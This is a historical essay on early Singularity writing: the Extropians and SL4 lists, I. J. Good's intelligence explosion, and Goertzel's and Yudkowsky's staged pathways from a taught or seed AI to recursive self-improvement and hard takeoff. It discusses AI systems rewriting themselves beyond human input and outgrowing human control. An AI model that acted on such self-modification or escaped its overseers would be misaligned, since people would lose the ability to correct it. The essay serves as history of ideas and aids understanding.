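# From a first general AI to self-improvement and hard takeoff: the staged pathways proposed in early Singularity writing

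## The people, the mailing lists and the ideas they started from

Around the year 2000, a handful of writers tried to describe, stage by stage, how the first computer program with general intelligence might improve its own software and become more intelligent than any human being. By general intelligence they meant the capacity to learn and reason in any field, as people do, which a chess program lacks. They called the end point the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which they thought people would no longer be able to predict events. They disagreed about how to get there. Ben Goertzel expected to teach the first such program, much as one teaches a child, and to let it modify itself once it had learned to write software. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-modification to begin earlier and to help build the general intelligence in the first place. He also thought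 that the rise past human level might be very fast, whereas Goertzel expected it to take years.

### Two mailing lists

Much of the argument took place by e-mail. The older of the two main lists opened in 1991 and belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Bell founded while they were graduate students. The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The Observer (1995) described a loose group of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians around the list. More says in recollections published by Roots of Progress that the institute had no money.

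At first only paying members could read the list, and nobody archived the early years. Yudkowsky learned of the gap in June 1999 and, in a post that month, compared it to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a guide to a searchable copy, the surviving messages number some 130,000, written by about 2,000 people over roughly eight years, on subjects from cryonics and nanotechnology to politics and AI. A successor list, extropy-chat, still runs.

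The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the programmers Hal Finney and Wei Dai all wrote there. For two weeks in September 1998, the members debated the Singularity with Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularized the term. A selection of fifteen posts from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes Yudkowsky among its contributors.

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer still in his teens, wanted something more practical. In April 1999 he opened the Singularitarian list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about. Its announcement repeated three complaints about the Extropians: too little talk of what to do now, too many weak posts, and nobody in the conversation with the resources to act. The SL4 list followed, and Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands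 for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised for ideas about the future. He explained that the scale originally measured which ideas a person could discuss without being shocked. Someone at level two, for example, could calmly discuss exploring the galaxy. Level four included the Singularity itself. SL4 was moderated and, as Yudkowsky wrote in an invitation to a live chat, its discussions usually favoured advanced topics over the basics. The list kept close ties to the Extropians, and the chat took place on the Extropy Institute's server. SL4 still carried news in February 2009, when Riikonen (2009) posted a report about the new Singularity University, but it had gone quiet by 2011.

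On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent the lists *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document he described as "the very first attempt to sketch a complete path to Singularity". He noted in a later addition that much of it was obsolete by July because he now had an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, today the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its founding to 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky worked there as a research fellow on seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own code.

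Goertzel, a mathematician by training, came to the same lists from the software business. He led the design of an AI system at Webmind Inc. in New York. After the company closed in 2001, he began again with a smaller design and a new company, both named Novamente. So he was writing about a program that he and his colleagues were already trying to build, while Yudkowsky wrote mainly about one he had not yet started.

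### What they inherited

Neither man invented the idea of raising a machine or of letting one improve itself. The idea of raising a machine goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing and his estimate of how long it would take to program one. Turing (1950) guessed that a machine able to carry on a convincing conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write the program, provided none of their work was discarded.

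To shorten the work, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain held "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimated that this would save more than 99 per cent of the direct programming effort. Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can usually think of a remedy.

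In this scheme the machine learns and a human being redesigns it. But Turing also suggested that a child machine might learn rules about its own reasoning, such as never to use a slower method when a quicker one is available, and that it might produce some of these rules itself. This raised the puzzle of how a machine's rules could change, since they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. Turing answered that learning changes only lower-ranking rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

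Turing also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", by analogy with an atomic pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. Turing thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reprints a passage in which John von Neumann describes a similar threshold for machines that build machines. He wrote that machines below a critical size build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones.

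In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He declined to predict what would come afterwards, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

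Good's argument does not establish how much better each new machine will be than the last, and if the gains shrink, progress may level off. To rule this out, the philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument Yampolskiy summarises, needs the extra premise that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next machine. Good also begins with a machine already far above every human being, while the writers of 2000 were mostly concerned with how a program of modest ability could get near the top of the human range.

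They had one real program to look back on for that stretch. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, had written AM (Automated Mathematician), which started with hundreds of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he had coded by hand. AM used them to alter small pieces of code in search of interesting mathematical concepts. It did well for a time and then stalled. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed the failure on AM's inability to discover new heuristics. His remedy was Eurisko, which stored its heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so that one heuristic could examine and change another. He intended the system to adapt itself in this way to fields as different as mathematics and computer chip layout.

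Eurisko became famous for its successes in chip design and in Traveller TCS, an elaborate game. The LessWrong encyclopaedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox describes it as one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Hall is less enthusiastic, writing that Eurisko and AM came closer than anything else to the kind of learning the field had wanted since the 1950s, but that both "ran out of steam". So many attempts had ended this way that AI researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Hall rejected this general conclusion, arguing that the scientific community is a system that keeps extending its own ability to learn, and that a machine that can match a human being could presumably match a community of them. Outsiders had little evidence about Eurisko, because its code did not come out until after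 Lenat's death in 2023.

In *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to SL4 about his seed AI design, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed that "heuristics-improving-heuristics a la Eurisko" would work in the background from the beginning, before the system could think about its own design.

### Vinge's essay and the word "Singularity"

Vinge gave the Singularity its name. In an essay first presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; people might join themselves closely enough to machines to count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought the routes that started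 from human beings were probably easier than pure AI.

Vinge's dates depended on hardware, because three of his four routes needed faster computers, and he extrapolated from several decades of steady progress. Since the software would probably take many false starts, he did not expect self-aware machines until computers were well beyond the power of a brain. If the Singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to begin leveling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. If it did happen, he imagined that it would surprise even the researchers and end the human era within perhaps a month or two, or perhaps a day or two.

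Vinge adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but did not share his hope that the machine would be docile. He wrote that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also distinguished his use of "singularity" from von Neumann's. In the 1950s von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but he apparently meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential.

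In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky complained that people were using "Singularity" to mean rapid technical change in general, a sense that many readers later met in the books of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The word was originally a comparison with the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Vinge had written that a novelist similarly cannot extrapolate a future that contains minds greater than the novelist's own. A second sense came from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function goes to infinity. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing speed doubled every two years and AIs running on those computers then took over the research. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. Counting the first two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky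 took this idea only half seriously and kept Vinge's meaning, which was the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the breakdown of prediction that follows.

### Self-modification and recursive self-improvement

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write in a programming language. Other software translates it into machine code, which a processor runs. Because source code is text, a program can in principle read and edit its own.

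A program might forecast tomorrow's temperature by giving today's reading a certain weight. The best weight is 0.73, but nobody knows this in advance, and the program starts at 0.10. Every evening a tuning routine tries a weight 0.01 higher and another 0.01 lower and keeps whichever would have given the better forecast. After 63 evenings the weight reaches 0.73. The program now forecasts better, but the tuning routine has not changed and will be just as slow next time.

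A second program can edit the tuning routine. It replaces the fixed step with one that doubles while the weight keeps moving in the same direction: 0.01, then 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. The weight now covers the distance in six evenings. This is useful self-modification, but it is still not recursive, because the part of the program that came up with the doubling step works no better than before. Recursive self-improvement requires that part to improve too, so that each version is better than the last at finding the next improvement.

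Editing one's own code does not guarantee this. Yampolskiy gives the case of an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, which someone applies to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain: a faster compiler knows no more tricks than a slow one. Nor does buying more memory count, in his view, although designing a better kind of memory would. He knew in 2015 of no working software that met the recursive standard. (He also keeps "self-modification" for changes that bring no improvement, such as the disguises of computer viruses. The writers of 2000 used it for any change that a program makes to its own procedures.)

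### Hard and soft takeoff

On SL4, a successful run of recursive self-improvement was usually called a "hard takeoff". On 5 August 2001 Yudkowsky defined the term to mean that the AI "has begun climbing a self-improvement curve" that "does not require significant additional human input" and "does not halt until human intelligence has been transcended by a significant margin". He added that takeoff might turn out to begin when an AI starts to modify its own code, but that the term does not refer to whatever happens at that point.

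The AI must improve itself without significant human help and end far above human level, but it need not do so quickly. An AI that works on itself for nine years without programmers and ends far above human level has had a hard takeoff in this sense. An AI that improves rapidly for a week but stops at the level of a bright ten-year-old has not, and neither has one that passes human level in a month because five hundred engineers rewrite it day and night. The word "significant" leaves some cases unclear. Yudkowsky expected people to keep teaching the AI late in the project and perhaps to give it more hardware, and he did not say how much of this help a hard takeoff could include.

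Many people nevertheless use "hard takeoff" to mean simply a fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky's other writing encouraged this. In an August 1999 post, he wrote that given a planetary network, some seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic".

A soft takeoff is a gradual rise past human intelligence, over years or decades, in which many people and many machines take part. Goertzel notes in his reading list *Radical Futurism for Newbies* that More thought a slow "Surge" more likely than a sudden Singularity. Under the 2001 definition, soft and hard takeoff are not strict opposites, because "soft" describes the pace and how many take part, while "hard" depends on human input and the stopping point. If a single AI needed no help but took twenty years, its takeoff would be hard by Yudkowsky's test, though most people watching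 would call it slow.

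## Goertzel: teach the AI first, then let it program itself

Goertzel also expected a hard takeoff, but he put it at the end of a long education. His pathway has four steps:

1. Someone builds a fairly intelligent AI that people can talk to and teach.
2. They teach it about programming languages, algorithms and data structures.
3. It begins to write, optimize and rewrite simple programs.
4. Once it has enough experience of software engineering and knows enough mathematics and AI, it begins to improve itself, and the hard takeoff starts.

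Goertzel listed these steps near the end of *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), a long description of his company's software. The company had just closed, on 2 April 2001 according to his essay *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). Up to fifty scientists and engineers had worked on the AI Engine at one time, and several dozen people kept working on it without pay after the closure.

In *Digital Intuition*, a book manuscript from the same spring, Goertzel estimated that the team had written 85 to 90 per cent of the code that "real AI" would need. But version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was probably too slow to run all of it, and its hundreds of interacting parameters still needed tuning. Version 1.0 was to complete the first of the four steps. Version 2.0, which Goertzel expected within a few more years, was to understand and improve its own source code. He therefore had a large,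 half-working program to support his account of the first step, but only plans for the other three.

### An AI that people can teach

Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". He wrote in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002) that, other things being equal, one system is more intelligent than another if it can achieve a more complex set of goals, or achieve its goals in a more complex set of environments. He defined a thing's complexity as the total amount of pattern in it, and a pattern as something simpler that approximately reproduces the thing. For example, "Write 01 fifty times" is a pattern in the hundred-digit string 010101... A chess program has little intelligence by this measure, however well it plays, because it pursues one kind of goal in one kind of environment.

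Goertzel had no numerical test of the AI Engine's intelligence, so he listed what version 1.0 should do: converse in simple English, learn what its users want to know, make forecasts from news and figures, exchange knowledge with other AI Engines, report on its own state and adjust its own parameters. He expected it to be much less intelligent than people overall but better in many particular fields. Adjusting its parameters is already a form of self-modification, though limited to settings its programmers provided.

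The AI Engine stores knowledge as a network. A node can stand for a word, a text, a concept or a procedure. A link stands for a relationship, such as similarity, and usually carries one number for the strength of the relationship and another for the system's confidence in it. Language processing, reasoning and learning all work on the same network, so the system can use a fact from a conversation when it reasons about something else.

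Goertzel came to rely on teaching partly because other ways of giving the system language had disappointed him. He recalls in the manuscript that his team first tried to have it learn language without guidance, which did not work well enough. They then took grammatical rules from collections of sentences that linguists had annotated, but the system still needed a way to adapt those rules through its own learning.

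Their answer was Baby Webmind, an untrained AI Engine that shared a small world of computer files, directories and web addresses with its teachers. It could carry out several dozen operations on them, and a teacher could type to it in a chat window while it worked. This way, it might connect the word "delete" with a file's disappearance, much as a child connects words with things and actions.

The teacher also had buttons for reward and punishment and controls for reporting emotions, and the screen showed the system's emotions. Baby Webmind's main goal was to be happy, and its happiness was a quantity that rose when its teachers were happy, when it discovered something interesting and when somebody pressed the reward button. Goertzel planned to redefine this quantity by hand as the system matured, because people evolved to be made happy by different things at different ages. His team could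 also enter facts directly in a formal language called KNOW, but he regarded this as a supplement to experience.

Much of the pathway's difficulty lies in this first step. An AI that can follow a conversation about files, and later about algorithms, needs a good part of what people mean by general intelligence. In Goertzel's plan, the AI needs this before it improves any of its own code, so human engineers have to supply the design.

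### Lessons in programming

Once people can explain things to the AI, they can start to teach it programming. Goertzel expected trouble in two places.

One was the control of reasoning. A system that knows a thousand facts can pair them in nearly half a million ways, and most pairs yield nothing useful, so it needs procedures for deciding which inference to try next. Mathematics and program optimization need special procedures, which Goertzel planned to teach through exercises that began with very simple problems and gradually became harder.

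The other was knowledge of the AI's own program. The AI Engine was written in Java, and Java source code does not show directly what a program will do when it runs. Goertzel hoped that a supercompiler, a tool Supercompilers LLC was developing, would help. An ordinary compiler translates source code more or less piece by piece. A supercompiler follows a program through the states it can reach, records these states and the moves between them as a graph, and uses the graph to write a more efficient program. Suppose a program contains a general routine for raising a number to any power, but only uses it to calculate squares. The supercompiler can discover this by tracing the execution, and replace the routine with a single multiplication.

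The graph mattered more for the AI's education than the faster program, because it would let the AI see what its own code does. According to Goertzel, his friends at the company had already solved the difficult problem of producing such graphs from Java.

But a graph of the code does not show why its programmers wrote it that way. An AI might see that part of its memory keeps items in a sorted tree without knowing that this makes them quicker to find. It would need to know about algorithms and data structures to understand that. Goertzel considered letting it read computer science papers, but he suspected that these would be harder than they looked, since scientific writing is less formal than it appears. He preferred to encode the knowledge in Mizar, a formal language that already covered much of classical and modern mathematics, and then translate it into nodes and links. Goertzel wrote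 that the team was already converting Mizar's existing mathematics, and that they would start on algorithms and data structures at once if they had unlimited staff.

Teaching could also change how the AI thinks. On SL4 in June 2002, Goertzel wrote that an AI would pick up many patterns of thought implicitly, by interacting with people in shared environments. When asked what kind of algorithm could do this, he said Novamente would use schema learning, the same general mechanism by which it learned other procedures. The last two steps of his pathway also depend on schema learning.

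### Schema learning

A schema is a learned procedure for perceiving, acting or thinking. The AI Engine stored its schemas in a form similar to a functional programming language, in which programs consist of functions that pass results to one another. It could also translate schemas into logical statements, so it could either run a procedure or reason about it.

Goertzel describes how the system learns a new schema. A process looks for important goals that the system is failing to satisfy in some situation. The system then uses inference to estimate how well its existing schemas would serve the goal in that situation. It builds new schemas, partly at random, from components that have worked for similar goals in similar situations. It also selects pairs of effective schemas, exchanges parts between them (crossover) and makes small random changes (mutation). These two operations come from genetic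 programming, a technique that breeds programs by trial and selection. The system gives credit to schemas that help with important goals.

Suppose Baby Webmind's teacher often asks for the latest report on some company, and the system has no good way to find it. One of its schemas searches all files for a name and returns the longest match. Another lists a directory and returns the newest file. By crossing them, the system could get a schema that searches for the name and returns the newest match. Inference saves time because the system can reject a schema without running it if, for example, it returns the oldest match.

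The AI Engine could represent a Java or C program as a schema in the same way, and then reason about it, mutate it or cross it with others. The taught AI is supposed to begin writing and optimizing simple programs this way. Practice on these gives it the experience it needs to work on its own program, which is much harder.

### Improving its own program

Goertzel saw the AI Engine as "just a big procedure, a big program, a big schema", so the last step, self-modification, was a special case of schema learning and needed no new kind of ability. The AI would represent its own Java code as a schema, analyse it with tools such as the supercompiler, and look for a version that achieved its goals better. If the new version were also better at schema learning, the process would become recursive self-improvement.

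However, the AI Engine was far larger than a schema for finding reports, which has a handful of components. The Engine had about a hundred types of node, and a change to one part could spoil the work of another. The system can try out a new way of finding reports in a moment, but it might need weeks of conversation and work to find out whether a new version of itself is more intelligent.

Goertzel's team found that schema learning needed an inordinate amount of computing power, and he took this as a sign of how hard self-modifying AI would be. A year later, he wrote that genetic programming took days to solve moderately complex problems, and that for steering a real system towards complex goals "millennia might be an optimistic estimate". He was counting on inference to shorten the search, but *The Webmind AI Engine* contains no measurement of how much time inference saved.

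Goertzel also wanted more computers for schema learning, and imagined using millions of personal computers around the world. Schema learning does not have to happen in real time, so the AI Engine could send these problems as "background thinking" to Webworld, a lighter version of its own software that ran on ordinary machines.

Goertzel's manuscript makes this look doubtful. In it, he explains that the system must use inference to judge a new schema, and that each Webworld machine doing this work must frequently consult the central database of nodes and links. The machines therefore need fast connections, such as those of a local network. Computers on slow lines could handle self-contained problems, such as tuning parameters from stored data, making plans more compact or grouping items. With the home connections of 2001, the millions of personal computers would have been of little use for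 judging new schemas, the task that mattered most to self-improvement.

Goertzel guessed that the rise to superhuman intelligence would take "a few years, not minutes", and he called this an intuition. In the manuscript, version 2.0 improves itself while engineers also keep working on it, and only later does the AI no longer need human programmers. His use of "hard takeoff" differs from the definition Yudkowsky gave four months later, because Goertzel counted the takeoff as starting when the AI begins to improve itself, even if it still needs a good deal of help.

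### Why he did not start with a small self-modifying program

Small self-modifying programs are easy to write, and Goertzel had described simple ones in two earlier books, *Chaotic Logic* and *From Complexity to Creativity*. By 2001 he no longer thought that anyone could develop one into an intelligence in a reasonable time. He argued that intelligence on a computer of practical size requires many highly specialized structures, and therefore a large and intricate program. A small program would have to acquire all of these structures through gradual changes in response to its environment, which he thought was more like repeating the evolution of life on Earth than building a mind.

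His own projects had pushed him towards this view. Goertzel relates that in 1994 he wrote a simple network of interacting agents in the programming language Haskell, and it did nothing interesting. He put this down partly to the language, which could support only a small network. The first real version of Webmind, in 1997, was bigger, but the team soon decided that a small assortment of nodes, links and agents would not be enough on their hardware. In 1998 they began to add specialized modules for reasoning, language, numbers and so on. Only two designs had failed, both on 1990s computers, so a different small program or a much faster computer might have done better.

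The 2002 paper contains a more general argument about efficiency. Goertzel wrote that with almost unlimited computing power, AI would be easy and would take only a few hundred lines of code. He adapted an idea from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The machine's memory holds a current program, which controls its behaviour, and a metaprogram, which chooses the current program. The metaprogram records the machine's history and searches all programs below a certain size for a simple one that would probably have achieved the machine's goals in the past. It puts that program in control until it finds a better one.

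Such a machine modifies itself from the beginning and needs no teacher, but nobody could build one. Even if the metaprogram searched only programs shorter than a thousand bits, the length of about 125 letters of text, it would have some 10^301 of them to check.

Goertzel nevertheless thought that an AI more intelligent than its creators would need this division into a current program and a metaprogram. He wrote that, in practice, the metaprogram must do better than exhaustive search. The current program must also be reasonably good from the start, because otherwise its behaviour gives the metaprogram nothing interesting to learn from. This is a good reason to teach the AI first, since a metaprogram can learn more from the record of an AI that converses and solves problems than from that of one that does almost nothing. In 2001 Goertzel wrote that he was not certain that Yudkowsky was wrong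 to introduce self-modification earlier, but that he had found no good way to do it himself.

### The global brain

Goertzel expected the AI to improve itself while working inside Internet products, not alone in a laboratory, and to change the Internet around it. He described this change as a metasystem transition, an idea he borrowed from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, in which a whole comes to dominate its parts. For example, once single cells had joined into animals, the easiest way to explain what a cell was doing was usually to look at the animal.

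Goertzel predicted that the Internet would go through two such transitions. In one, which he bet was no more than ten years away, AI programs acting for websites, companies, governments and private users would interact so intensively that nobody could explain any part of the network without referring to the rest. Clusters of AI servers, some of them running the AI Engine, would do the most demanding work and pass smaller problems to people's own computers through Webworld. In the other, people would merge with this global mind to form a "global brain" of humans and machines, as more of what they said and thought passed through the network and AI systems connected their thoughts with those of others.

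The AI Engine would thus be part of the global brain when it began to improve itself. Goertzel concluded that the global brain would become superintelligent along with it, and that people, as members, would be drawn into the change. But he gave no reason to think people would continue to matter to the system. If the AI no longer needs human programmers, it may not need other human contributions either, and people would not become more intelligent just by being connected to it.

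### Novamente: schemas before source code

In 2002 Goertzel changed where self-modification would begin. His team was now writing Novamente, in C++ instead of Java. (He had told SL4 in April 2001 that a Java program used about four times as much memory as a comparable one in C++.) In the first experiments, Novamente would rewrite the schemas that controlled its thinking, but not its C++ code. The schemas were programs in a high-level language that the team had created and named Sasha, after Sasha Chislenko, a collaborator who had died.

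The plan appears in a message that Samantha Atkins, another member of SL4, quoted on 27 February 2002. Her quotation doesn't name the writer, but he is evidently Goertzel, since he calls Novamente "our new AI system, the Webmind successor". He expected a schema in the first version to run about a hundred times slower than an equivalent C++ program. The team had a fairly detailed design for a second version, with better optimization, that would be only about ten times slower.

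Goertzel accepted the tenfold loss of speed to keep the system's complexity manageable. Eugene Leitl, who disagreed with him, believed that there was a limit to the complexity of anything one person could build, and that a team's limit was not much higher. He predicted that people who wrote an AI by hand would fall short. Goertzel replied that he was confronting this barrier instead of hiding from it. Novamente was very complex in both design and behaviour, and he thought it would be much easier to manage if it modified Sasha programs and left the C++ alone.

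Leitl was not persuaded. He wrote that an AI bootstrapping itself needs more computing power, so it seemed wrong to move away from the hardware at that stage. Atkins sided with Goertzel. She thought that people, and perhaps some layers of a self-modifying AI, needed clear and powerful concepts to work with, and that automatic tools could later turn the results into fast code and recover some of the lost time. Leitl's worry was serious, because schema learning already used more computing power than anything else in the system, and a tenfold slowdown would turn a month of computing into ten months. Goertzel's approach depended on a slow search through sensible changes finding more improvements than a fast search through changes that mostly broke the system.

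The exchange also led Goertzel to distinguish degrees of self-modification, which he illustrated with the brain in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted the same day. A human brain can learn new ways of thinking while its basic learning mechanisms stay fixed. An improved brain might add new neurotransmitters, and a still more flexible one might replace its neurons with something else. Goertzel said he might work out a mathematical version the following month, and his paper on the subject dates from March.

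In that paper, Goertzel called self-modification "noetic" to the degree that changes in a system's state increase its intelligence, and "dynamical" to the degree that changes in how the system operates do so. The way a system operates need not be written down as code, since it may be only a pattern in how the system's state changes over time. Baby Webmind would modify itself noetically by learning where its teacher keeps the reports, and dynamically by learning a better method of searching. Although both kinds of self-modification make a system more intelligent, a system could show a high degree of both without any recursive self-improvement.

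Goertzel also tried to define "substructural" self-modification, in which a system changes its basic components. His example was a person with a chip in the brain who can multiply a ten-digit number by a nine-digit one in a tenth of a second. But learning a new skill also lets people do things they could not do before, and he decided that the difference was mainly one of degree. He suggested thinking of a computer system as a series of levels, from the hardware up through the operating system, the programming language and the AI program to the easily changed parts of that program. Intelligent changes at a lower level tend to have larger effects.

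Novamente's schemas belong at the top of this series, above its C++ source code. The Sasha plan therefore adds to the 2001 pathway a stage in which the AI changes how it thinks before it can rewrite the program underneath. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, Goertzel (2011) later defined self-programming as a system's learning about any feature on which its intelligence critically depends, a definition that does not mention code. In 2002, though, he did not think an AI could improve indefinitely by changing its schemas. He argued that any finite system has a ceiling on its intelligence as long as its basic components stay the same, and he still expected the most powerful self-modification to come when Novamente could rewrite its own source code.

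## Yudkowsky: an AI built to rewrite itself

Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI designed from the beginning to modify itself. In his plan, the AI blindly tunes parts of itself while programmers are still assembling its mind, then uses its growing intelligence to redesign itself. People do most of their teaching after that, whereas Goertzel's pathway starts with teaching.

Yudkowsky called such a program a seed AI, and wrote on the Extropians list in November 1999 that he had invented the term. Rob Harris, another member, had seen it on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and had thought it was a flashy name for artificial life. Harris asked how anyone could make a program "understand" its own code, as Yudkowsky's definition required.

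Yudkowsky referred him to a section of his design notes, and *The Plan to Singularity* gives a one-minute version. In it, an AI that understands a subject such as computer code can represent instructions in its own data structures, notice simple facts about them, connect those facts with purposes, and invent a program to meet a goal. Given a short program, for example, it might notice that a loop goes through every item in a list, understand that the loop's purpose is to find the largest, and write a version that keeps track of the largest item as the list grows.

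### A bottleneck, then a snap

Yudkowsky announced the design notes, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, on 7 September 1998, when they were about half finished. He credited Max More with provoking them. Although More expected people to build a human-level AI eventually, he doubted that it would immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky tried to list every property of a self-improving AI that would affect whether this would happen, and realized that he had a separate document.

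Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) relates an AI's power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware the AI can use, and efficiency is how much intelligence its software gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can optimize its code better, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent still.

How far this goes depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. Suppose programmers add 10 points to the AI on some scale of intelligence, which lets it find optimizations worth another 5, and those lead to another 2.5. The gains will never add up to more than 20 points. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If the first 10 points instead lead to another 10 or more, and so on, the AI keeps improving. He used the name Transcend Point for the level at which this begins.

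Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, because an AI that does not understand how its parts fit together can only make those parts work better. He pointed out that Eurisko had never been able to program new subjects for itself. Once an AI understands its architecture, it can design new abilities, so he predicted "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards", with the snap starting below human level and rapidly passing it.

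Yudkowsky thought the AI would not stop at human level, because a program with every human ability would also have a computer's speed at simple tasks. He imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him. This combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, then pause for a fraction of a second while he checked a million moves.

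Yudkowsky also gave an argument for More's side, that people all have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at that level. He replied that people do not wire their own brains. A genetically specified process wires them, and it does not improve when the person improves. His reply removes one reason to expect a stall at human level, but it is not evidence for a sudden takeoff.

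Yudkowsky thought the outcome also depended on hardware. If the first seed AI were so inefficient that it needed a hundred times a brain's computing power, optimizing it would free an enormous amount of power for further improvements. If it ran on a tenth of a brain's power and could not get more, it might stay near human level for years, though he thought ten at most. He kept both cases in the extracts he posted to the Extropians as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He admitted that he was only guessing when he called architecture the last bottleneck.

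### Code as the first environment

An AI that has to understand its own architecture needs to be good at code, so Yudkowsky wanted it to start there. In June 1999 Emlyn O'Regan, who had been reading the design notes, asked whether he would put the AI in a simple simulated space or give it full vision and natural language. Yudkowsky answered that an AI does need a sensory environment to ground its thoughts, but that it already lives in code, which is richer than any environment people have seen. Unlike Baby Webmind, which needed a teacher to show it what "delete" meant, Yudkowsky's AI could change an instruction, run the program and observe the result. What it learned this way would also help it improve itself.

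Still unsatisfied, O'Regan objected a month later that optimizing your code to get better at optimizing your code sounds circular and empty, and that the AI would need an outside standard for what counts as better. Yudkowsky replied that optimizing draws on many abilities rather than one, such as analysing causes, combining parts into designs and applying rules of thumb, and that the AI can measure how well each does on its own piece of the problem.

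His example came from Eurisko. Applying the heuristic "Examine nearby cases" to the heuristic "Investigate extreme cases" gives a specific and useful rule, "Investigate cases close to extremes". The next day Yudkowsky compared the AI to a corporation with many specialities. All its abilities work together to improve each one, so no ability has to improve itself alone. He thought other environments would provide analogies and make some ideas easier to reach, much as programmers learn languages they will never use, but he thought the AI could do without them.

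The Eurisko example answers the charge of emptiness, because the program did produce new heuristics. But it does not show that the process keeps going, and Eurisko eventually stalled. Yudkowsky also asserted, without giving an example, that improvements made on code would together produce abilities in other fields. An AI that has only ever worked on programs cannot directly test whether it is getting better at, say, conversation.

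### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought that people are bad at programming because they have no sense for code comparable to sight. In *The Plan to Singularity* he compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. He wanted to give the AI what he called a codic cortex or codic modality, a part that would process code as the visual cortex processes light.

Yudkowsky took the model from David Marr, a vision researcher who had described how a visual system gets from a flat image to solid objects. Marr placed a "2½-D" stage between the two, in which the system extracts successive layers of features, such as edges and then surfaces. Yudkowsky told O'Regan that AI needed 2.5-D code rather than 2.5-D vision.

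The fullest account is in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). A person reading a tic-tac-toe program goes through it line by line and builds an argument about what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of the actual code and starts reasoning from memory about what it is supposed to do. An AI with a codic modality would see all the code at once, as far as its working memory allowed, along with the code's larger features.

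A pointer holds the address of an item in memory. A null pointer holds no address, and a program that tries to follow one usually crashes. Suppose one line follows a pointer without checking whether it is null, but a line three hundred lines earlier guarantees that it never is. A human programmer has to remember the guarantee, while the AI would perceive both the missing check and the guarantee as features of the code, the way people perceive an edge.

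Yudkowsky worried that even this was too neat to be a real perception. He suggested simulating each line of code on perhaps a hundred carefully chosen inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of what it does. A line that behaves the same way on 1,099 of these inputs but differently on the number zero would stand out.

With the codic modality, the AI would first notice features of code, much as a person sees that a knife has a sharp edge before thinking about what sharpness is for. It would then form concepts such as "tic-tac-toe" from those features, and only then imagine code to fit a concept. The modality itself would not write programs. Yudkowsky therefore did not count existing software as a modality. An optimizing compiler does some of the same operations, and a spreadsheet represents budgets very well, but neither is part of a larger mind that forms concepts from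 what it perceives. Deep Blue examines individual chess positions but does not detect patterns that recur across its whole search.

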